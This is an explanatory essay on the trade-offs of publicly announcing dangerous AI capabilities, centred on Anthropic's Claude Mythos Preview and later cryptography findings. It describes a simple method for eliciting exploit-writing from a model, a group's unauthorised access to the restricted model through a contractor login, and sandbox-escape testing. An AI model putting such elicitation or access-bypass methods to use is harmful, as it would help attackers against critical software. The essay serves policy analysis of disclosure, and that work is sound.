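# Announcing dangerous AI capabilities: warning attackers or enabling accountability

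## What a developer can disclose about a dangerous capability, and to whom

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause severe harm. The usual examples are breaking into computer systems and making biological weapons. A developer that finds such a capability has to decide whom to tell and how much. It can publish the finding, report it to a government in confidence, share it with a few chosen outsiders, or say very little. Publication lets citizens, legislators and independent experts judge what the developer does next, but it may also give useful information to criminals, hostile states and rival companies.

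Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, faced this decision in early 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April it published an announcement, a technical post and a long system card about the model, which it did not plan to release to the public. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

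### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in a few weeks of testing, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, where automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. The technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), added that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to turn into an attack.

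Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a weakness from exploit development, which means working out how to use a known weakness to make software do something unauthorised. An attacker needs both. Epoch AI compared about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained that Anthropic's own testers also worried most about this skill, meaning the model's ability to turn flaws into working components and join them into complete attacks.

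Anthropic held the model back because broad access could speed up attackers as well as defenders. It gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. The idea was that they would repair important systems before models of similar skill became common. (At least one group got in without permission, through a vendor, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*.)

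Some accounts confuse Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are separate models from June 2026. Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. Anthropic reported in a later system card that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

### Thresholds, safeguards and uplift

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or restrict release. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a model, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known kinds of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can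 significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make and use novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company found it hard to be confident about whether Mythos Preview met the CB-1 threshold, but applied the matching safeguards anyway. It judged that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. Neither finding explains why Anthropic withheld the model. The company states in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains these thresholds. Outsiders therefore could not check the decision against a threshold that Anthropic had set in that policy beforehand.

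Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already have. The result depends on which tools are used for comparison. For these weapons, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, when AI models were much weaker, so its results include help that people could already get from other recent models. In one trial, it asked biology PhD graduates to construct a catastrophic scenario. All their plans had critical shortcomings, while experts could consistently construct largely feasible ones. Uplift also depends on who gets the help. NTI's *Risky Business* describes two routes to misuse that OpenAI named when it classified its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological capability. Beginners could learn to make dangerous materials, and experts could make them more easily.

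### Five kinds of content

An announcement can disclose that a capability exists, how strong it is, which tasks it covers, which prompts and tools the developer used to elicit it, and what safeguards surround it. Anthropic published some information of each kind.

A developer can state in one sentence that a capability exists, but outsiders can hardly check the claim. When Anthropic made its announcement, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Carlini and colleagues could describe only a few. For some of the others, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that documents the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company already had the file in April. Until then, outsiders can't tell from the hash what the file contains,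 and Carlini and colleagues note that it could be empty.

The most striking measure of Mythos Preview's strength comes from a test in which it turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that would normally contain such an attack, and Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two bugs. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with early access, saw the model succeed at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, though against very weak defences. Before April 2025, no model could complete those tasks.

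Anthropic did not publish an overall false-alarm rate. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, emphasizes this omission. It matters because skilled people would still have to sort through the results if the model also reported thousands of imaginary flaws. Anthropic did say that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but this is not a false-alarm rate. The technical post partly addresses the gap. Most of the bugs it covers are memory-handling errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, and the researchers had found no false positives in FFmpeg. It remains unclear how often the model raises false alarms about kinds of flaw that no tool can confirm.

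In outside testing, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulated network of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Results like these help defenders decide what to fix first, but they also give attackers a rough idea of where such a model would be worth trying.

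The researchers used a simple method to elicit the capability. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container, started the model in Anthropic's ordinary coding tool, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. A second copy of the model then checked whether the resulting report was real and interesting. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The description of this method may be the most informative thing Anthropic published for someone trying to judge the danger, because it shows how little skill the user needs. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit overnight and had a working one in the morning. The method is also the part that a stranger could most easily copy with a different model.

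Anthropic monitored its partners' use for three categories of activity, ranging from work that is almost never innocent, such as developing computer worms, to everyday work such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of this automatically because it had vetted the partners, and it said that generally released models would get stricter treatment. Developers need to report capability and safeguards separately, because a reassuring score with safeguards on could come from a weak model or from a strong one with weak safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research group FAR.AI, recommends that developers publish test results from before and after they apply safeguards.

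### Why there is no patch date

Computer security already has a routine for publishing dangerous facts. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainer in private, the maintainer writes a patch, and then the finder publishes the details. Anthropic promised to release the files behind its hashes within 135 days of reporting each flaw. The routine works because installing the patch ends the danger from that flaw.

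A capability has no equivalent fix. Repairing the OpenBSD bug does not stop the model from finding another, and a developer's safeguards cover only its own models. Just Security argues that safeguards can work as a strategy only if every model with the dangerous capability has them, including Chinese open-source models, and that restricting release only delays the danger. Hacking is the favourable case, because a model that finds vulnerabilities can also help fix them.

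Defences against biological misuse give a developer less to plan around. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers what would happen if companies released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, that help amateurs make bioweapons. Greenblatt suggests that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at first, and that some far more advanced level of biodefence could remove all of it. Nobody can say when biodefence will reach that level, so a developer cannot schedule publication for after it does.

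### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types of hazard he describes in *Information Hazards* apply directly to the Mythos announcement.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Anthropic's files on working browser exploits fit the description, and the company published only their hashes.

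An idea hazard is a risk created by spreading a general idea, even without the details. In Bostrom's example, merely demonstrating that an atomic bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. Anthropic disclosed this kind of idea when it said that a general-purpose model it had not explicitly trained for hacking could write complete exploits on request.

An attention hazard is the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already "known". An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, and anything that singles out the promising ones shortens the search. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders to start using generally available models immediately, because Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Anyone could have discovered this by trying, but attackers can also learn it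 by reading the advice.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. The paper catalogues these harms but doesn't address how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information, which is most of what a developer would need to know.

### Who can receive the information

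A developer can disclose different information to the public, governments, vetted reviewers and other developers. A confidential channel is any way of sharing findings with a government or a chosen reviewer but not the public.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving commercially sensitive facts about how developers train and deploy models only to governments. Evidence of dangerous capabilities, test results and descriptions of safeguards would go to governments, independent experts and developers that contribute information of their own, but not to the general public. Requiring developers to contribute in return gives them a reason to join and prevents free-riding. A government would need secure systems, technical competence, legal authority and independence to use the material, and Kolt and colleagues admit that governments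 will have to build up this combination.

Vetted reviewers can partly make up for the public's lack of access by checking what a developer withholds. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes this for risk reports, in which a developer sets out the wider evidence on how dangerous its models are. The developer would keep the full report and publish a redacted version. Named outsiders with no financial ties to the developer would then say publicly whether the redactions hide important evidence.

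Anthropic disclosed something about Mythos Preview to every kind of recipient. It published the three documents, held discussions with US officials, and gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations and the evaluation group METR. Google, which trains competing models, received access as a launch partner.

### The two positions

One argument for saying little in public is that nobody can take a publication back. A developer can privately reach many of the relatively few people able to repair the damage, as Anthropic did with its partners, whereas a public announcement also reaches unknown people who might misuse it and need only one good lead. Publicity about biological weapons could itself lead to deaths. Greenblatt guesses, with great uncertainty, that open-weight models able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, and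 thinks the number might depend heavily on how much attention AI-enabled bioterrorism gets. A few well-publicised incidents could inspire imitators, as mass shootings in the United States have done. Greenblatt concedes in a footnote that the essay might add to the problem, but still considers public discussion worthwhile, though not obviously so.

The case for accountability starts with the people a developer's choices could harm. Anthropic chose which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. Schneier on Security grants that the company appears to be acting responsibly, but objects that it will miss things, and that when it misses something in a hospital or a power grid, the people harmed will have had no say. Fifty companies also lack the knowledge of the whole research community, particularly about medical devices, industrial controls and other specialised software. Confidential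 briefings do not give the public a say, because citizens who do not know about a warning cannot ask whether their government acted on it. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* complains that AI companies in general warn of approaching dangers while becoming less open about their work.

The essay on Schneier's blog calls for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. The accountability side does not ask Anthropic to release the model, and much of what it does ask for looks compatible with caution. The public would learn a good deal about Mythos Preview from its false-alarm rate, for instance, while an attacker without access to the model would get little practical help from it. Whether to disclose that the capability exists is a harder question, because outsiders cannot question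 a decision they have never heard of, but the news alone is enough to create an idea hazard.

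## How an announcement can help attackers and defenders

Before an announcement can lead to an attack, someone has to notice the news, judge that an attempt is feasible, choose a model and a task, get access to the model, and succeed against whatever defences exist. An announcement can make some of these steps easier, and defenders who read the same news can make others harder.

How much an announcement helps attackers depends on what they already know. A criminal group that uses AI models every day probably learned little from Anthropic's Mythos Preview announcement beyond how strong the next models would be. The news could matter more to someone who had never thought of asking a model for help with an attack. That person could not simply sign up for Mythos Preview, but they could try the published method on a weaker, publicly available model such as Opus 4.6.

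### Attention as a cause of attempts

Ryan Greenblatt raises this worry as a qualification to a demand for openness. Suppose a developer goes ahead without the safeguards it had planned because it thinks the benefits outweigh the expected deaths. Greenblatt thinks it should publicly acknowledge how many deaths it expects and defend the choice. But the acknowledgement could itself do more harm than good, especially if it drew media attention. Once people learn that a model may be able to assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks, Greenblatt expects more of them to try. Some might mean no harm and only want to see whether it's possible, which would still be risky. Knowing which tasks a model can help with might also make misuse easier. (Greenblatt would at least have developers report to a third party that decides what to publish, since they have a strong conflict of interest.)

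Curious people can add to the risk even if they mean no harm, because someone who gets dangerous instructions out of a model as a dare can post them or show others how to do the same. But most curious people would give up much sooner than a committed attacker, and few would go on to equip a laboratory, so a 50% rise in attempts could mean a much smaller rise in harm. Greenblatt's claim is an expectation about how people behave, and the historical evidence for it is limited but interesting.

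### Al-Qaeda's message of April 1999

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter, bought two computers in Kabul that, according to the seller, came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. One of the files was a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the organisation, had sent to Atif on 15 April 1999. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological and chemical weapons. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done this, he explained, by repeatedly worrying in public that such weapons were easy to make from readily available materials.

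He may have had William Cohen in mind. In November 1997 Cohen, then US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of Cohen with the bag.

Al-Zawahiri and Atif started a weapons programme in May 1999 with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe for a dangerous strain of anthrax but failed to get one. Al-Zawahiri was unhappy with the results and dropped the microbiologist in 2000. A former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree then headed the programme, working in a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. The programme did not lead to an anthrax attack, but a US commission concluded in 2005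 that it had got further than intelligence agencies had first estimated.

The message is unusually direct evidence that public warnings can draw attackers' attention. Al-Zawahiri told a colleague in private that such warnings had given him the idea, and the two began work within weeks. But he could have been wrong about his own group's motives. Osama bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998. George Tenet, the former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which the group would have heard about regardless of what American officials said. Al-Qaeda might well have started a similar programme a little later without the warnings.

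The message can show that warnings sometimes contribute to an attempt, but not how often. Cullison found it because al-Qaeda acted on the idea and then lost its computers, and nobody has a comparable record of the groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing.

The programme also stalled well after warnings had drawn al-Zawahiri's interest. Officials had described these weapons as easy to make, and he believed them, but a trained microbiologist then could not obtain the starting material. An exaggerated warning may therefore lead to attempts that fail. This is less reassuring when the warning is about an AI model that really does help attackers. Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist was the fastest, safest and cheapest way forward, and a model with substantial uplift could do part of a specialist's job, although it could not have supplied the pathogen.

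### Access to Mythos Preview on the first day

A more recent case seems at first to support Greenblatt's argument. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since.

The details of the breach weaken its connection to the announcement, because the group relied on a contractor's login, which few readers of the announcement had. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group combined the credentials of a member who worked for Anthropic as a contractor with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the leak had exposed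 some of Anthropic's past practices, which let the group guess where the model was located.

The group was probably interested in unreleased models before 7 April, since Bloomberg's source said the group also had access to several other unreleased Anthropic models. Before the announcement, Fortune had also reported that Mythos existed, after Anthropic exposed details about it in a publicly accessible database. The announcement may have prompted the group to try that day rather than a week later, or the model may only have become reachable that day. It isn't clear from the reporting which explanation is right.

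After gaining access, the group reportedly built simple websites and launched no cyberattacks. From what has been reported, its members were merely curious and did little harm. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

The incident is better evidence about restricted access than about attention. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He inferred that China must already have the model too. That is a guess, though a spy agency would plausibly try harder than a group of hobbyists.

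### Why single incidents are not enough

To test the attention argument properly, a developer that monitors its models could count suspicious requests per thousand active users in the weeks before and after an announcement. It could count requests from existing customers separately, to see whether the news changed the behaviour of people who already had access. The comparison would still be hard to interpret, because developers often release a new model, attract new users and change their filters around the time of an announcement. For example, a new filter alone could double the number of requests flagged as suspicious.

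California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says* describes how criminals went through every step from the idea to a working exploit. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence arm, called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and said that Google had good reasons for withholding further details. A report on a single case like this cannot show whether attempts rose after an announcement, or what the criminals had read beforehand. Some attackers clearly needed no prompting from the Mythos news, since Anthropic had reported five months earlier, in November 2025, that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using its technology.

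### What happens after someone discloses a software flaw

The data on software flaws are much better, because researchers can date both the disclosure and the attacks. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) summarise their 2012 study of records that the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers in ordinary use around the world.

Bilge and Dumitras began with publicly known flaws in Windows and Windows software. They identified malicious files that Symantec's antivirus products had linked to each flaw and searched a history of downloads for the earliest appearance of those files. If a file appeared before the disclosure date, attackers had been exploiting the flaw before the public knew about it.

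They found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, and for 11 of them nobody had previously known about the early attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. They were mostly small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Criminals also quickly began using flaws they had not exploited before. For 42% of the other flaws in this part of the study, exploits appeared in the data within 30 days of disclosure.

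The 100,000 figure is the top of the range, and it counts distinct malicious files rather than attempted break-ins or infected computers. Criminals can repackage one exploit as many different files, but Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging alone could explain such a large increase. They thought it more likely that criminals were copying exploits that had already worked in real attacks. The 18 flaws were also not typical, since attackers had used every one of them before it was publicly disclosed. The method finds early files only if antivirus software later recognised them, so it probably undercounts attacks before disclosure and exaggerates the increase.

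Even if heavily discounted, this is fairly strong evidence that publication can turn a secret used by a few people into a tool for many. It doesn't settle whether disclosure was a mistake. Supporters of "full disclosure", the policy of publishing a flaw at once even if no patch exists, expect attacks to rise but count on the pressure to make companies patch faster. Early disclosure also undermines the market for secret exploits, where buyers sometimes pay in instalments that stop once a patch appears. Bilge and Dumitras measured the increase in attacks but not how quickly people repaired their computers, and they say researchers would need such data to judge the whole trade-off.

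The result applies only partly to AI capabilities. Someone who discloses a flaw identifies the program to attack and often how to attack it. An announcement that a model is good at hacking names no target, and an attacker still needs a suitable model, so it would probably increase the number of attempts much less. But defenders can't patch a capability as they can a flaw. The closest match in the Mythos case will come when Anthropic releases the files behind its hashes, since each release will be an ordinary flaw disclosure.

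### When publication helps defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics used the same analogy against OpenAI. Two master's students who rebuilt the model pointed out that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides relied too heavily on the analogy with computer security.

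Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the published knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and whether they can use it. Some publications contain everything needed for an attack, while others are useless without money, equipment and further expertise. Publication therefore matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it.

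Which attackers benefit from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. Publishing a discovery that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made helps even very capable attackers, while publishing ready-made exploit code helps people with hardly any skill. An announcement about an AI model can also help people with little skill if they have access to a similar model, because the model supplies much of the skill. Without such access, the news alone gives a beginner almost nothing to use.

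Publication helps defenders if it alerts them to a problem they had not noticed or gives them an idea for solving it. It helps more when more people start working on a solution, when a good solution is possible, and when that solution can spread easily. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, the warning is redundant. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse for publishing that another group would soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

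Ordinary software flaws are relatively easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Viruses can be even harder to defend against, since scientists have found no vaccine for some of them. Shevlane and Dafoe give uranium enrichment as an extreme case, because centrifuge plans don't help anyone build better bunkers against nuclear weapons.

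They tentatively place AI research closer to the harder cases than to software flaws. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Their example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone. People could stop trusting familiar voices, but they would lose something useful. Software that detects fake voices might require surveillance of calls and would sometimes flag real voices.

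Mythos Preview doesn't fit this pessimistic picture very well, because it attacks software, the easiest of these systems to repair. The difficulty is the number of flaws it found, almost none of which maintainers had fully patched when Anthropic announced the model. A model that helps make biological weapons fits the picture much better. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a framework rather than measurements, and they leave out benefits of openness unrelated to security. They also consider the publication of research, code and trained models, all of which give an attacker more to work with than a statement that a capability exists.

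### The case against security by obscurity

Computer security researchers generally distrust secrecy, and not only because flaws are easy to patch. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew how it worked.

Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy can help. A company that builds the best defences it can and then hides the design makes attackers work harder. But when secrecy is the main protection, the company may feel safer than it is, and outsiders who could have found its mistakes never get the chance. This is why security researchers, who mostly accept a private warning first, widely agree that the public should hear eventually.

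Hall and colleagues' most useful example for the defenders' side is the history of anonymised data. Companies and governments once believed they could safely publish a dataset once they had removed the names. Around 2000 and in the years after, researchers showed that they could identify people in such data, including users of AOL and Netflix. Hall and colleagues credit these attacks with making organisations take the risk seriously. General warnings might have had less effect. Organisations now seem less willing to publish sensitive datasets, and researchers have developed mathematical ways to limit what a dataset reveals.

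This is a good argument for telling people about flaws in a system they rely on, but it applies less directly to a model's power to harm other systems. Outsiders who learn about a browser flaw can help fix it. If they learn instead that a model can write exploits, there is no single thing to fix, and there may be thousands of organisations to warn. Hall and colleagues themselves advise against copying security's disclosure procedures unchanged, partly because it is often unclear who has a stake in a problem with an AI model. They find only limited parallels between AI misuse and older security debates about the misuse of encrypted messaging and other privacy tools.

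They also identify a drawback of openness that has no good equivalent in security. AI developers train and filter models against numerical measures of success, and people can game a measure more easily once they know what it is. More generally, a description of a model's safeguards may help people evade them. But if developers hide the measures, outsiders cannot properly analyse how the model works.

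### Two findings about cryptography

Whether an announcement helps attackers or defenders depends heavily on who has to install the fix, as two announcements from 2026 show. Both concern digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack that the model Mythos Preview found on a signature scheme called HAWK. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover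 a secret key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry before publishing the full method with demonstration code. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), another cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public post. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they withdrew it after confirming Anthropic's central finding. They had known about the attack for weeks, so the 17 hours don't measure how long they needed to evaluate it.

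Attackers could not use any of this, because nobody had deployed HAWK. The defence was one decision by one team. HAWK's designers could have doubled the key size instead, but that would have made the scheme much less attractive. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), called this an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the new standards are still under review. His optimism depends on AI not undermining every hard mathematical problem that cryptographers might use.

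The other finding concerned RSA, one of the most widely used systems in cryptography. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, had made it cheaper to forge signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys and had found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Some legacy systems still use keys of this old length. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

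An attacker may have real targets here, because some old systems still use 1024-bit keys. Owners can move to longer keys, but each has to do it separately, and some may not know they have a problem. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, the solution is available but expensive to spread, like new locks. The people still using 1024-bit keys had also ignored earlier warnings. Experts had already deprecated the keys, and in September TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) had described a practical forgery technique against them.

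Because of those earlier warnings, the November announcement could do less harm and less good. Attackers already had one published route to forgery, so DeepMind's results gave them an attack that needed fewer resources, rather than a new idea. The announcement probably still helped a little by giving security staff a new reason to ask for money to replace old equipment, but Kovacs's report includes no count of replacements or attacks.

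### A warning without the details

In its July post, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that had immediate consequences for real systems. It left the answer to future discussion among academics, governments and industry, and a related problem arose within months.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that unreleased models from both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematical problems behind online encryption. *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the companies had informed the US government and did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. Both companies were withholding the details, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* (Ferris, 2026).

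The public statement gives attackers the general idea without a method. An attacker with a comparable model now has better reason to spend money looking for one, but other attackers can do little with the news. Most defenders can't do much with it either. A bank that doesn't know which mathematical problem is weaker can't tell which of its systems to replace first. It can speed up changes it was already planning, though the US National Security Agency was urging organisations to prepare for attacks by quantum computers before the announcement. Much of the specific benefit to defenders therefore depends on what the government does with the confidential version.

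The subject might have drawn attention even without an announcement. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) described days of speculation before the statement. An Anthropic engineer had shared a link to a forthcoming statement by a panel of cryptographers, and Elon Musk had repeated a rumour that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA. Germany's cybersecurity agency said on 30 November that its experts were intensively reviewing claims of that kind. It was unclear whether the rumours were related to the companies' findings. Still, they drew attention to a possible weakness in a named, widely used system and took up defenders' time, without giving anyone a reliable account of the danger. A developer deciding whether to make an announcement should allow for leaks of this sort.

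### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation helps to separate the two effects. The numbers here are invented. Let expected harm be the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and the average harm from each success. Suppose that an announcement raises attempts by a fraction *a*, while defenders who hear it cut the success rate by a fraction *d*. If the average harm stays the same, the announcement multiplies expected harm by:

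(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*)

Harm falls only if this is below 1, which means that *d* has to be greater than *a*/(1 + *a*).

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and 2% succeed, there are 20 successful attacks. Suppose an announcement raises attempts by half (*a* = 0.5), to 1,500. If defenders also cut the success rate by one third, to about 1.33%, the number of successful attacks stays at 20. If they cut it by only one fifth, the number rises to 24, and if they cut it by half, it falls to 15.

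| Increase in attempts (*a*) | Cut in success rate needed to break even (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 900% | 90% |

Defenders can tolerate a very large increase in attempts if their fix is nearly complete, so publishing a software flaw can make sense even though attacks multiply afterwards. If attempts really rose 100,000-fold, the break-even *d* would be 99.999%. An updated computer can meet that standard for a particular flaw because the patch removes the flaw, but a population of computers can't if many owners never install the patch.

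The formula assumes that new attackers are as competent as existing ones, which is often too pessimistic. If the new attackers are mostly curious amateurs who succeed one fifth as often, a 50% rise in attempts adds only 10% to expected harm, and the break-even *d* drops from one third to about 9%. Al-Qaeda's programme shows that a newcomer's success rate can be very low, though an AI model with substantial uplift would raise it. The announcement might also lead existing attackers to switch to better tools, which would make them succeed more often and offset some of the defenders' work.

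Timing also matters, because attackers can respond to the news the same day, whereas defenders may need months. Suppose that attempts rise by half for a year but defenses improve only after six months. To keep the year's total of successful attacks from rising, defenders would have to cut the success rate by two thirds in the second half of the year. If defenses improved immediately, a cut of one third would be enough. A private warning before publication, like the one Anthropic gave HAWK's designers, lets defenders make some repairs before the extra attempts begin.

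For some dangerous capabilities, *d* may stay small however much warning defenders get. A hospital can prepare for an outbreak, but it can't install a patch against a new pathogen, and better screening of DNA orders works only if the companies that sell DNA adopt it. A public announcement might lead them to adopt it sooner, but it might add little if health agencies and DNA companies already knew about the risk and lacked money or legal powers rather than information. If the announcement enabled defenders to cut the success rate by only 3%, a rise in attempts of just over 3% would cancel the benefit.

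## What rival developers and states learn from an announcement

Rival developers and governments can benefit just from learning that a capability exists, because they can build their own models, whereas most criminals need someone else's before an announcement is much use to them. An engineer proposing an expensive project normally has to persuade somebody that it might work. Once a competitor has made it work, the remaining questions are how long it will take and what it will cost.

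Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival could build a vulnerability-hunting model for $100 million and would earn $200 million if it succeeded. If its managers put the chance of success at 30%, they expect to earn $60 million and should turn the project down. If a competitor's announcement raises their estimate to 80%, they expect to earn $160 million and should go ahead, even though they have learned nothing about how to build the model. Managers who already put the chance at 75% would have gone ahead without the announcement.

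An announcement can also leave rivals with fewer approaches to try. A rival that believes Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for hacking can spend less on specialised hacking data and more on a better general model.

A rival that copies a published method still needs a capable model, whereas one that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gets the capability without having to develop it. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires access to the stronger model. Just Security says distillation is part of the reason Chinese companies have matched American models so quickly.

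Anthropic announced what Mythos Preview could do but held the model back, which made distillation much harder. Founder Park, a Chinese outlet for startup founders, saw this as a serious problem for companies behind the frontier. In a piece translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, it warned that if the best models stay private, these companies will struggle even to find out how those models work.

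### OpenAI's restricted model

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI had further trained this version of its existing GPT-5.4 to refuse fewer requests for legitimate security work. It could also help experts look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

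The software developer Simon Willison took the model to be OpenAI's answer to Mythos. Schneier on Security wrote that OpenAI had called it too dangerous for general release. OpenAI gave a narrower reason for limiting access, which was that the model was "more permissive", and said that its existing safeguards were good enough for broad deployment of its current models. OpenAI's post did not mention Anthropic.

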